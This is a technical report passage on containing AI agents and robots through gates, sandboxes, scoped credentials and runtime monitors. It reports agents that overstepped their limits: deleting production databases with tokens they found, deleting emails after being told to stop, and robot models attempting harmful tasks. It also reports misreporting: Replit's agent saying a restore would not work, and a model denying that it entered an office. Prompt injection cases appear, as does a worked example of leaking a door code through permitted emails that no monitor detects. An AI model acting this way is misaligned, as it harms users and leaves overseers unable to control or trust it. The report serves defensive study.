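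In prompt injection tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attacks succeeded at different rates on tasks where tools returned text and tasks where the agent worked from browser screenshots. OpenAI's models were more vulnerable on the browser tasks. The testers connected every model to Chrome through the same thin layer of tools, so the results don't reflect the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions.

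Opening a web page is easier to check than a click because the call contains an address, which a gate can compare with a list. Claude Code accepts rules of this kind for its web-fetching tool, such as one that allows only github.com. But Anthropic warns that if the shell is also available, the agent can use other programs to reach any address. The second condition then fails because there is an effector outside the gate. A gate that checks only the address also has little information about what the agent will do on the page, since the same site may have one button for reading a message and another for deleting it.

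Eykholt and colleagues list a container among the protections that OpenClaw offers for browsers. The container protects the user's computer, but not the accounts the browser is logged in to. Giving the agent a separate account with few rights would limit the damage. Requiring approval before the agent submits a form would also help, but it would interrupt the agent at many ordinary steps. Preparing the plan in advance, as CaMeL does for screen-using agents, controls which clicks can occur but not what is under the cursor when the agent clicks.

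### Named tools and the Model Context Protocol

A call to a named tool with labelled arguments gives the gate more information to check than a shell command or a click. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common way to connect agents to such tools. An MCP server lists its tools, each with a name, a description and arguments, and the agent's harness passes the model's calls to the server.

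The harness can check whether a call may leave the agent, and the server can check whether the user's login allows it. Codex asks for approval of some MCP calls based on the tool's *annotations*, labels that can mark it as read-only or destructive. Claude Code lets users allow or block tools by server and tool name, and it always asks before using a tool whose author marked it as requiring user interaction.

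The server's author writes the labels and descriptions, so a careless or dishonest one can make a destructive tool look harmless. Descriptions can also contain hostile instructions to the planner, as in Shi and colleagues' tests. A company can reduce these risks by connecting only to servers it trusts, but then its agents have fewer tools.

Some rules also depend on a tool's arguments as well as its name. Claude Code skips any rule in its settings files that restricts the arguments of an MCP tool. A user can block particular values with a startup option, but a cap like the $1,000 limit on refunds needs a custom script that runs before each call, a gateway like Amazon's, or a check on the server. The server is often the best place for a cap because a check there applies to every client, including any script that calls the same service.

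Narrow tools take time to build, and an agent stops when it needs one that doesn't exist. Developers are then tempted to also give it a shell and a password for the service, which lets it bypass the narrow tools.

### Passwords within the agent's reach

In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies. The agent was doing a routine task in *staging*, a test copy of the company's systems, when a credential didn't match. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the agent searched the code, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The token was meant for managing web domains. The disruption lasted 30 hours.

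According to Railway's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the request was valid, so Railway's programming interface carried it out as it would for any script. Someone deleting the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the older interface that the agent called deleted it immediately. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable. Railway later restored the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete.

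A gate in the coding tool could have recognised the word for deletion in the web request, which contained a token, but not that the volume held live customer data. The second condition failed more seriously, because anyone with the token could reach the effector without going through Railway's safer website. The AI Incident Database reports that the token was in the project's code. If so, a limit on reading outside the project would not have helped.

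The accounts differ on why a token for web domains could delete a database. According to the AI Incident Database, every token for Railway's command-line tool had blanket permissions. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed, but the setup process didn't make the choice obvious and steered users towards a token with too much access. In either case, the token had too much access before the agent found it.

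Other agents have mishandled credentials with less damage. Anthropic's log includes one that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal compute cluster. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review, read the computer's environment variables instead and exposed live passwords. Environment variables are settings that programs inherit when they start, and developers often keep passwords in them. In both cases the second condition failed, because anyone who obtains a secret that the planner can read can use it to bypass the gate.

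Claude Code's default makes this somewhat more likely. According to Anthropic, in Manual mode it asks before its file tools read anything outside the project folder, but in auto mode it reads those files without asking. Claude Code users can block these reads, and Codex users can make chosen files unreadable while still letting the agent write to the workspace.

A designer can also remove the secrets before the agent starts. In Codex's cloud version, a setup phase can use the network and stored secrets, such as passwords, to install what the project needs. OpenAI then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline by default. This keeps the agent from leaking the secrets, but it also means the agent can't test code that has to log in to a real service.

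When an agent needs access, the service can issue a token that has a narrow scope and expires soon. Railway's MCP server has users log in through a browser and choose which projects the agent may reach, then issues short-lived tokens without storing any on disk. OpenClaw offers temporary cloud workers whose credentials expire after ten minutes. Expiry keeps an agent from using a forgotten token it finds months later, but the narrow scope matters more because an agent can delete data with a single request before the token expires. A token limited to web domains could not have deleted the PocketOS database, even if it had never expired.

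Railway's MCP server has a fixed set of tools. This rules out actions that aren't in the set, but a planner can still misuse a tool that is, so Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set means "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong.

Restricting network access protects against misuse of tokens that nobody knew were there. In the cloud design that Brooker describes, the agent's environment can send data only through the gateway, so an agent that finds a token on disk can't use it unless the gateway allows the call. However, an administrator has to approve every new service in advance. Railway also extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface. The delay helps whatever caused the mistake, but customers who do want their data gone have to wait two days.

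### Effects that come later

A gate checks an action when the agent proposes it, but a file or scheduled job can do damage after the session has ended. For example, an agent might add a line to a program that a colleague will run next week. The gate receives an ordinary edit and has no record of the later run. Claude Code's auto mode doesn't check such edits inside the project, partly because people can review them through version control. If nobody reviews the line before the colleague runs it, the third condition has failed.

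Claude Code checks for some delayed effects. By default, its classifier blocks agents from installing scheduled jobs or keys for remote login. Outside the bypass setting, it doesn't automatically approve writes to git's folder or Claude Code's settings folder. It also prompts the user before a command that enters another folder and runs git there, because that folder may contain hooks. These protections cover known places where code can be stored to run later, but an ordinary project has many others.

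Approvals can also stay in force after the task they were meant for. In Claude Code, approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends, but choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command saves a rule that applies to future sessions throughout that repository. A command that was safe for one task can therefore run without a prompt during a later one, when the code it starts may have changed. This fails the fifth condition, because the user has in effect removed the gate for that command. Making every approval expire would fix this but bring back the prompts users were trying to avoid.

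Stored text can influence a later planner even if it is never executed. Agents keep notes, conversation histories and project instructions, and the harness adds them to the model's input in later sessions. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026) points out that permission prompts don't establish whether the agent should trust such files. The gate may have approved a note months before it affects a decision.

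Stored text can bypass every check on tools, as OpenClaw's *skills* show. A skill is a folder of instructions for a task, and OpenClaw gives them the same trust as the operator's own. Suwansathit and colleagues examined a published skill that claimed to provide financial data. Its instructions listed a malicious program as something the user had to install first. The agent would pass this on, and a user who complied would run the program outside OpenClaw's controls. The second condition fails here because the user becomes an effector that isn't behind the gate.

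OpenClaw installed skills without a signature or any other check that the contents were genuine. Signatures would show who published a skill, though a malicious publisher can sign one too. Starting each session with an empty workspace would remove stored instructions, but many people use a personal assistant because it remembers earlier work. Deletion also has to be complete. In IBM's second test, storage meant to be temporary persisted from one container to the next, so one user's files could reach another user.

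### When one agent gives another its orders

Many agents hand parts of a task to *sub-agents* that have their own conversations and tools. As in boundary laundering, a sub-agent treats the orchestrator's instruction as a message from its user. This can cause harm even without an attacker. Suppose a user asks why a website is slow, and the orchestrator tells a sub-agent to delete old servers. A gate that receives only the sub-agent's conversation will treat that instruction as the user's request. The gate fails the third condition because its evidence of consent came from a planner.

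Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the instruction when the orchestrator delegates the work, while the user's original words are still available for comparison. It checks again when the sub-agent finishes, since something the sub-agent read may have hijacked it while it worked. The first check can block the delegation, but the second only attaches a warning to the results, because the sub-agent has already acted and discarding everything it found would waste legitimate work.

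Users can also write rules about sub-agents, such as refusing any call that requests a particular model. But such a rule doesn't match when the planner doesn't specify a model, so it doesn't reliably control which model a sub-agent uses. The most reliable fix is to give each sub-agent fewer tools than the orchestrator has. A sub-agent that can only search files can't delete a server, whatever its instructions, but the orchestrator then has to make every change itself, which removes some of the benefit of delegating.

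Only one of OpenClaw's 470 advisories concerned communication between agents. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute this to how new the feature is, not to an absence of risk.

### Gates the agent can change

OpenClaw's default setup doesn't isolate the gate from the planner the way OpenSSH isolates its monitor. According to Eykholt and colleagues, OpenClaw typically runs with all the user's privileges and can access its own code and settings. An injected instruction could therefore, in theory, make the agent turn off its security features. They think a patch couldn't fix this, because it follows from letting the agent act as the user.

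OpenClaw did have to patch a related flaw. It gave the model a tool for changing the gateway's configuration and blocked changes to a list of sensitive settings. Developers maintained the list by hand and didn't add some new settings to it. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), a hijacked model could change how commands ran or weaken the operator's policy, and the changes could survive a restart. This breaks the fourth condition, that the planner can't alter the gate. Since version 2026.4.23, the model can change only a short list of harmless settings, and the user has to make any other change by hand.

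Suwansathit and colleagues counted 121 advisories (25.7%) for OpenClaw's gateway, more than for any other part. In one flaw, a tool call could set the address to which the gateway connected, and the gateway sent its own access token there. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, since the gateway used its own authority at a destination supplied by the planner. Another 13 advisories concerned lists of people allowed to give the agent orders. The software matched senders by names they could change, so a stranger could take a trusted person's name.

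Suwansathit and colleagues trace these faults to a design in which each part of OpenClaw makes its own decisions about trust, with no single boundary that enforces the policy. The OpenClaw project doesn't count prompt injection as a vulnerability unless it gets past a policy, a login check or a sandbox. That rule is reasonable for sorting bug reports, but the default setup has no sandbox or approval prompts, so an injected instruction faces few barriers.

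Running the gate on a separate machine, as OpenClaw's cloud workers do, meets the fourth condition much better. Companies that use Claude Code can take a smaller step by having administrators put permissions in managed settings that users can't override. A project's settings file also can't start a session in auto or bypass mode, so an agent can't gain those permissions for the next session by editing the file. Separation takes more work to set up, and Eykholt and colleagues found that OpenClaw's many levels of policy were hard to understand and easy to misconfigure.

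### Rules that exist only in the prompt

In some incidents, the only safeguard was an instruction to the model. Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, had connected an OpenClaw agent to her inbox and told it to ask before acting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said the instruction was lost during *compaction*, when the harness shortens a long conversation to make room. The agent then tried to delete emails and continued despite repeated messages telling it to stop. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, states that the agent deleted hundreds of emails and that Yue had to intervene physically.

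No gate protected the email account, so the second condition failed. A rule in the mail tool requiring approval for each deletion would have survived compaction, because it would not have been part of the conversation. A stop button in the harness would also have worked better than a message to the model, though it might have come too late to save some of the emails.

The same condition failed at Replit, a company whose agent builds and runs software for its users. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing the agent during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent changes to live systems. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze had not affected the agent's access to the database. The agent also told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't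 work, but he recovered it.

Anthropic's log includes an agent that tried to run a *migration*, a change to a database's structure, on a production database. Anthropic doesn't say what permissions the agent had, but it could evidently attempt to change a live system that its user didn't want changed.

Replit responded by connecting its agent to a development database and the published app to a separate production one. According to Replit, changes during development therefore don't directly modify live data. Unlike an instruction to freeze, this separation holds even if the model ignores or loses what the user wrote. The company also announced a planning-only mode and better ways to restore data.

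Separating the development and production databases also slows development. In the forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a Replit user accepted the reasons for two databases but called them "a little annoying" for an app under active development, and asked how to go back. One reply suggested connecting the live app to the development database. Another suggested having the agent write a script to copy development data into production. Both give the agent a way to change live data again, so the containment fails the fifth condition because the users have removed the gate themselves.

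## AI models that control robots

The language models behind coding agents can also control robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models now hold the top two places on one index of robot-control benchmarks, ahead of every model built specifically for robots. When a language model plans a robot's actions, the robot no longer repeats a program that a technician taught it. The model can misread a scene, follow a stranger's instruction or propose a motion that nobody has tested.

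### From a request to a motion

Suppose someone asks a robot for the blue cup. In many designs, four layers handle the request.

The first is a *reasoning model*, which works out the steps. Google DeepMind's version is Gemini Robotics ER 2, where ER stands for "embodied reasoning". Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the model observes the room, breaks the task into steps, passes them on and tracks progress until the task is done. A step might be "pick up the blue cup".

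A *learned policy* turns that step into movement. A policy is a rule for choosing the next motion from what the robot senses, and here the rule is a neural network. If it takes both images and words, engineers call it a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA. Engineers train the policy on recordings instead of programming the motion line by line. To make the recordings, a person steers the robot through the task hundreds of times by remote control, as an interviewee explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. A policy already trained on other robots needs fewer examples. Parada reports that DeepMind's smallest policy typically adapts to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200.

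The third layer is a *motion controller*, which converts the policy's targets into motor signals at high frequency. *Simulation and Human Mocap* describes one called HOVER, a neural network that accepts hand positions, joint angles or a walking speed. A language model could hardly do this job alone because it takes too long between commands. *Robot-Use Agents* attributes the delay to the models' slow reasoning and to limited internet speeds.

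The *safety-rated layer* comes last and consists of the protective stops and the limits on speed and force. "Safety-rated" means that engineers designed and tested the layer to a standard that limits how often it may fail dangerously.

Parada writes that ER 2, the reasoning model, can detect people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a feature of this kind as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A factory that relied on it would depend on the planner to catch its own mistakes, so the factory still needs a separate stop.

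### The Simplex architecture

A gate that blocks a command to a moving robot must replace it with another action. Blocking a refund leaves everything as it was, but a robot rolling towards a wall keeps rolling if the gate only blocks a command.

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out a way to provide one in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It is called the *Simplex architecture*, and it works like this:

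1. The machine has two controllers. The advanced one performs well, but nobody can verify it. The trusted one is simple and perhaps clumsy, and engineers have proved that it keeps the machine safe within known limits.
2. Before the machine runs, engineers work out its *recoverable states*, the combinations of position and speed from which the trusted controller can always avoid an accident.
3. While the advanced controller runs, a monitor measures the machine's state at short intervals and predicts where the machine could be by the next check.
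4. If the machine will still be in a recoverable state, the monitor lets the advanced controller continue.
5. If it might not be, the trusted controller takes over. The monitor can return control once the machine is safely back inside the limits.

Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. Engineers now call this kind of design *runtime assurance*. A learned robot policy fits well in the role of the sophisticated controller.

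Take a cart that heads for a wall at speed v, with brakes that slow it by a. It needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so its state is recoverable as long as the distance to the wall, d, satisfies:

d ≥ v² / 2a

At 2 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 2 m/s every second, the cart needs 1 m. The monitor can't wait until exactly 1 m remains, though. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds, and the advanced controller can accelerate the cart by up to 1 m/s². By the next check, the cart could have covered 0.205 m and reached 2.1 m/s, from which it needs 1.10 m to stop. The monitor therefore lets the advanced controller continue only if:

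d ≥ 0.205 + 1.10 ≈ 1.31 m

Suppose the cart is 1.50 m from the wall. The monitor allows the next command, and the advanced controller accelerates as hard as it can. At the next check, the cart is 1.295 m from the wall and moving at 2.1 m/s. Accelerating for another 0.1 seconds and then braking to a stop would take 1.43 m, which is more than the distance left, so the monitor switches to braking now. The cart stops 19 cm from the wall.

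Like a speed cap, the monitor works the same way whatever made the controller accelerate. But its calculation depends on how quickly the brakes can slow the cart. If a wet floor halves their effect, the same cart hits the wall at about 1.35 m/s, even though the monitor is working as designed.

### Separate models and merged ones

DeepMind keeps reasoning and motion in separate models. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's newest VLA on November 10. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. The ER model followed the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96% of the time, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report. At that rate, a robot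 that handled 1,000 brackets in a shift would get about 40 wrong. The report adds that DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts or how long the trial lasted.

Success rates vary a lot between tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success rose from 0% with the earlier model to 93% for closing a toolbox lid and to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

Other designs merge the layers. An *end-to-end* model takes in the request and camera images and outputs motion, with no separate planner. A general-purpose language model can also both plan and act by writing code that controls the robot. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes Google's general model controlling Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. To throw away cans, Spot had to step on a bin's pedal. The model first practised in a simulation it had built of the bin.

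Until recently, AI models were poor at controlling robots. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, and did better when they supervised an already trained controller. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a more recent test, in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and a camera in its head. Each model got five practice episodes for each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details.

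OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in all 30 episodes that involved playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart, and in 31 of the other 70. Every model could walk to a goal without knocking into packages. But across 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry to stay in the washing machine. The test measured whether models could finish a task in simulation, where mistakes couldn't hurt anyone.

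Merging the planning and action layers removes one place to put a gate. One of DeepMind's two models passes instructions to the other, so a gate can check an instruction such as "give the knife to the child" and block it, although the policy might still do something other than what an instruction says. In an end-to-end model, the corresponding step is a large set of numbers that nobody can interpret reliably. When a language model controls the robot through code, a gate can check the code, but this has the same difficulties as checking a coding agent's scripts.

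There is still a boundary between the model and the motors, because every command has to reach the motion controller as a position, a speed or a force, however the model produced it. Ordinary software can cap the command there, a Simplex monitor can override it, and a safety circuit can stop the arm. But a model that runs code on the same computer that stores the speed limit may be able to change the limit, so the safety-rated layer should run on separate hardware.

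### Gentle motions that do harm

A safety layer that measures only speed, force and distance would not stop a hospital robot from handing a patient the wrong medicine. The arm could move slowly, touch nobody and stay well inside its workspace, because the harm depends on what is in the bottle and what the doctor prescribed. Simplex has the same limit. Engineers can write down the states from which a cart can avoid a wall, but the system's measurements don't distinguish between two white tablets that look the same.

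The reasoning model might notice the mistake, but a model that gives good answers about a situation may still act badly in it. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first with written questions and then in control of a simulated robot. Their written answers were nearly always safe, but when controlling the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings. One of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The scenarios were designed to provoke failures, so this figure doesn't predict how often the same thing would happen in a home. But developers can't rely on written tests to judge how safe a model will be in a robot.

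Models also carry out harmful requests that they understand. RoboHarm, a test published in September 2026, put three models in control of real two-armed robots and asked them to do five hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) lists stabbing a baby doll and mixing chemicals among the experiments. If the 97% also covers all 300 trials, some robots must have started a task before the model refused it. Popular AI argues that the machine itself needs limits. A cap on speed or force would help with the stabbing, but it wouldn't stop a robot from slowly pouring one chemical into another.

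A gate for such cases has to check what an action means. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, by Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), presents one called RoboGuard. An operator writes general rules, such as "do not block emergency exits". A second language model, which the person giving the robot orders can't address, applies the rules to the robot's current map. If the map shows an exit at door 3, the model turns the rule into a logical formula that forbids the robot from ever stopping there. Ordinary software then checks the planner's proposal against the formulas. If they conflict, it looks for a plan that obeys the formulas and changes the original as little as possible.

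Under attacks designed to make the planner produce unsafe plans, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to less than 2.5%, and safe plans still worked. As with the logical gates for software agents, persuasive wording can't change the result of comparing a plan with the rules. But the rules apply only to things on the robot's map. If the map labels door 3 as a cupboard when it is an exit, RoboGuard won't stop the robot from blocking it. RoboGuard also needs a plan made of named steps, which an end-to-end model doesn't supply.

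Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether a model can make such judgements itself. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* introduced the first, with 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions, drawn partly from hospitals' injury reports. It also tried giving models a "constitution", a written list of rules to follow, and the highest alignment rate was 84.3%. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) added a version covering common-sense physical risks, such as handing a child a hot cup of coffee. In July 2026 Parada announced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

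The newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, contains several hundred harmful requests disguised as normal ones. 凤凰网科技 reports that ER 2 resisted 82% of them and Gemini 4 Argon 99.5%. Gemini 4 Argon is the general-purpose model, however, and the report gives no score for Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moved the arms at Mercedes. All these benchmarks also measure a model's judgement, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that judgement got worse when the model had to steer a robot at the same time.

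### Evidence that a step worked

A robot can also do harm by continuing after a step that failed. If its gripper slips while it opens a cabinet to put a glass away, and it carries on with its plan, it will push the glass into the closed door. The motion controller may have reported success because it sent the motors their signals.

*ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate from Huawei that advances a task only on evidence that the last step took effect. Each thing a device can do has a contract that sets out the conditions for starting, the intended effect, the evidence that will count, and the rules for what may follow an interruption. In one contract, a heater has to bring something to between 79 and 81 °C. The gate does not count a reply of "done" from the heater as evidence. It requires three consecutive readings in that range from a separate sensor, taken one second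 apart and none more than 20 seconds old.

In another task, the robot has to pick up an object, open a cabinet, put the object inside and close the door. The planner may ask to repeat a step, and the gate's answer depends on what has happened so far:

| Situation | What the gate allows |
|---|---|
| The robot tried to open the door, and a sensor confirms that it is still shut | Another try, if the contract permits one and the allowance for retries isn't used up |
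| The door was open but has since closed, and the object isn't in yet | Opening it again, without using up a retry |
| The robot put the object in, but no sensor can confirm it | Looking again, or stopping |
| The door is still open | No second attempt to open it |

The third row is difficult because the robot can't tell whether its action worked. For example, a robot might drop a tablet into a patient's cup just as something blocks its camera. If the tablet missed the cup, the robot should drop another, but if it landed, another would double the dose. Li and colleagues prove that when no observation can distinguish the two cases, and nothing can undo a repeat, no controller can guarantee that it will finish the job, never repeat it and never falsely report success. Before acting again, the controller has the same information in both cases, so it must make the same choice in both, even though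 only one calls for another tablet. ADF-EA looks for more evidence and stops if it can't settle the question, which avoids a double dose but leaves the patient without a confirmed one.

In simulated tests, ADF-EA completed all 14 tasks that it should have been able to complete, and sent no command that broke a contract. In household tasks, agents made all three necessary repairs and never wrongly repeated a step when evidence stayed missing. In tests with five agent frameworks, ADF-EA blocked all 50 calls to unavailable devices, which agents without the gate made. Real sensors fail in messier ways than simulated ones, and people have to write the contracts correctly. For example, a contract that checks only whether a tablet is in the cup will accept the wrong tablet.

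Such a gate shouldn't accept the planner's own account as evidence either. In 62 of 100 runs of one scenario from Bhamidipaty and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had done so.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

The trusted controller in the cart example only had to brake. A controller for a conventional robot arm can be even simpler, because it can just cut the power and brakes on the joints will hold the arm in place. In machine-safety standards, an immediate power cut is a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, the machine brakes under power and then switches off. In a category 2 stop, it comes to rest and the power stays on.

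A humanoid on two legs falls over if the power goes off. As a rough guide, treat a robot 1.7 m tall as a stiff rod that tips over from its feet. Its head then reaches the floor at:

v = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7 m/s

That is more than ten times 0.61 m/s, the highest speed at which the contact formula allowed an arm to hit someone's chest. A real robot's legs would probably fold, which would soften the landing. But a 70 kg robot falling on a person is dangerous even at much lower speeds, so an emergency stop that cuts the power could injure the person who pressed it.

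If a walking robot's joints freeze in mid-stride, it topples even with its power on, because it can't place a foot far enough ahead to catch its weight. In the simplest model of walking, the foot has to land ahead by the robot's speed multiplied by √(h/g) for the robot to stop, where h is the height of its centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 m/s with the centre of mass 0.9 m up, that distance is 0.30 m.

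So a humanoid needs something like Simplex in which the trusted controller takes a step, crouches and perhaps kneels before the power goes off. This controller needs working motors, a sense of balance and information about the floor, and it is far harder to verify than a brake. It also needs time. If the robot takes two seconds to get down, a person walking towards it covers 3.2 m, and allowing for the robot falling at full length adds another 1.7 m. Few factory aisles have room for the total of about 5 m. A wheeled base that stays upright without power avoids the problem, and a fence around a humanoid keeps people out of the area where it could fall.

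The standards for industrial robots developed around arms that stay in place when they stop. ISO is preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether on legs or wheels. It was a working draft in 2025. ISO projects commonly take about three years, so the finished standard may not arrive before 2028. Until then, each integrator has to work out from general machine-safety rules what counts as a safe stop for a robot that can't simply be switched off.

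## Harm that passes through a working gate

Engineers can move a password out of an agent's reach, run the gate on a separate machine and give a humanoid a way to crouch before its power goes off. Even if they make every repair of this kind, so that all effectors are behind the gate, the planner can't alter it and people leave it switched on, two of the five conditions for containment can still fail. The gate may be unable to tell a harmful action from a harmless one, and some harm may not require any effector that a gate controls.

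### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce, however well someone builds it. The monitor follows a program's steps and halts the program just before a step that would break the rule. It has a record of the steps so far, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. This restricts the rules in three ways:

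1. The rule must judge each run of the program by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that follows may put it right. The program could stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will mend it.
3. Every violation must show after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a rule of this kind a *safety property*, meaning that some definite bad thing never happens. Write σ for a run, σ[..i] for its first i steps, and P for the set of runs that obey the rule. P is a safety property if:

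σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i] τ ∉ P

In words, every run that breaks the rule reaches a step i after which no continuation τ can make it acceptable.

Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows everything. The first file read moves it to "file read", where it halts the program at any attempt to send. Most gates for agents refuse a call and let the agent continue, but Schneider regards replacing a forbidden step with a permitted one as much the same as halting.

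Access control is a safety property, because the violation is the forbidden operation itself. A rule that nobody should wait forever to use a shared printer isn't a safety property, because the printer could still become free no matter how long someone has waited. Adding a time limit makes the rule a safety property, because a violation then happens at a definite moment.

### Holding steps back

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) also let the monitor insert steps, or suppress a step while the program continues as if the step had happened. They call this monitor an *edit automaton*.

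An agent might move money by debiting one account and then crediting another, under a rule that the books must balance. They don't balance after the debit alone, so a monitor that can only halt the agent has to refuse the debit, and no transfer ever goes through. An edit automaton holds the debit, reports success to the agent, and releases both entries when the credit arrives. If the credit never arrives, the books stay as they were. Databases treat transactions in much the same way, and Hempel and colleagues cite this result as the basis for deferring effects in Kairos.

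Edit automata can enforce every safety property that a halting monitor can, and some other rules too. Roughly, they can enforce a rule if an endless run obeys it exactly when the run keeps reaching points where it could stop without breaking the rule. The rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens does not meet this condition. A program could open files 1 and 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, open 4, and continue this way forever. It eventually closes each file, but at least one is always open, so the monitor never reaches a point where it can release the actions it is holding back.

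The monitor also has to be able to simulate the step without carrying it out. Ligatti and colleagues point out that it can't simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, and then determine whether to actually send it. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, a gate can block a payment, but it can't stop the payment deadline from passing.

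### A leak made of permitted steps

Some harms can be detected only by comparing one run with another, which neither kind of monitor can do. Suppose an agent may read a file containing a four-digit door code and may email a supplier to arrange deliveries. An attacker has hijacked the planner and can read the supplier's mail. The planner proposes six ordinary emails, each asking for a delivery on a particular weekday. With five weekdays to choose from, the six emails allow 5⁶ = 15,625 sequences, enough to encode any of the 10,000 possible codes.

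Every step is within the agent's permissions, and no email contains a digit. The same six emails would be harmless if the warehouse's schedule had produced them. They leak the code only because a different code would have led to different emails, and the monitor has no record of the emails the agent would have sent in that case. This is why Schneider concludes that no execution monitor can exactly enforce the rule "no information flows from here to there".

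A monitor can prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule, such as no email after reading the file. Like the blanket rules that Costa and colleagues tested, this rule blocks legitimate work, because the agent can't arrange real deliveries once it has read the file. A cap on the number of emails is another safety property. At one email a week, the code would take six weeks to leak, and the company could change the code every month.

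Schneider's limit applies to mechanisms that only observe steps. It doesn't apply to compilers and theorem provers, because they analyse the program itself and so have information about all its possible runs. If an agent writes its plan as a program before reading anything, a checker can analyse that program too, and could find that the delivery day depends on the contents of the file. An agent that chooses each step as it goes has no such program, only the model's weights.

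### Answers that people act on

A person who acts on an agent's answer is also an effector. Even without tools, an agent can persuade a reader or write a program that someone runs on a machine outside the gate. Hempel and colleagues leave harm done by an agent's response text outside the scope of Kairos, as most gate designers do.

Researchers argued about this case before language models could write a usable plan. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) found that even an *oracle AI*, which only answers questions, was hard to control. Bostrom later listed some of the reasons, which the essayist Gwern summarises in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. An oracle might give answers that lead its users to ask easier questions, or that make the world simpler and so easier to predict. Its owner might also misuse it, even if the oracle itself is safe.

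In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a research group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI and argued that researchers were overlooking a safer design, which he called *tool AI*. An agent and a tool AI both calculate which action would best serve some aim. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool AI explains it to a person, who can ignore it. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and has no goal that tricking the driver would serve. Karnofsky argued that programmers can nearly always separate the two steps, so even a very capable AI could run in "tool mode". In this report's terms, he was proposing a planner whose only effector is the person who reads its output.

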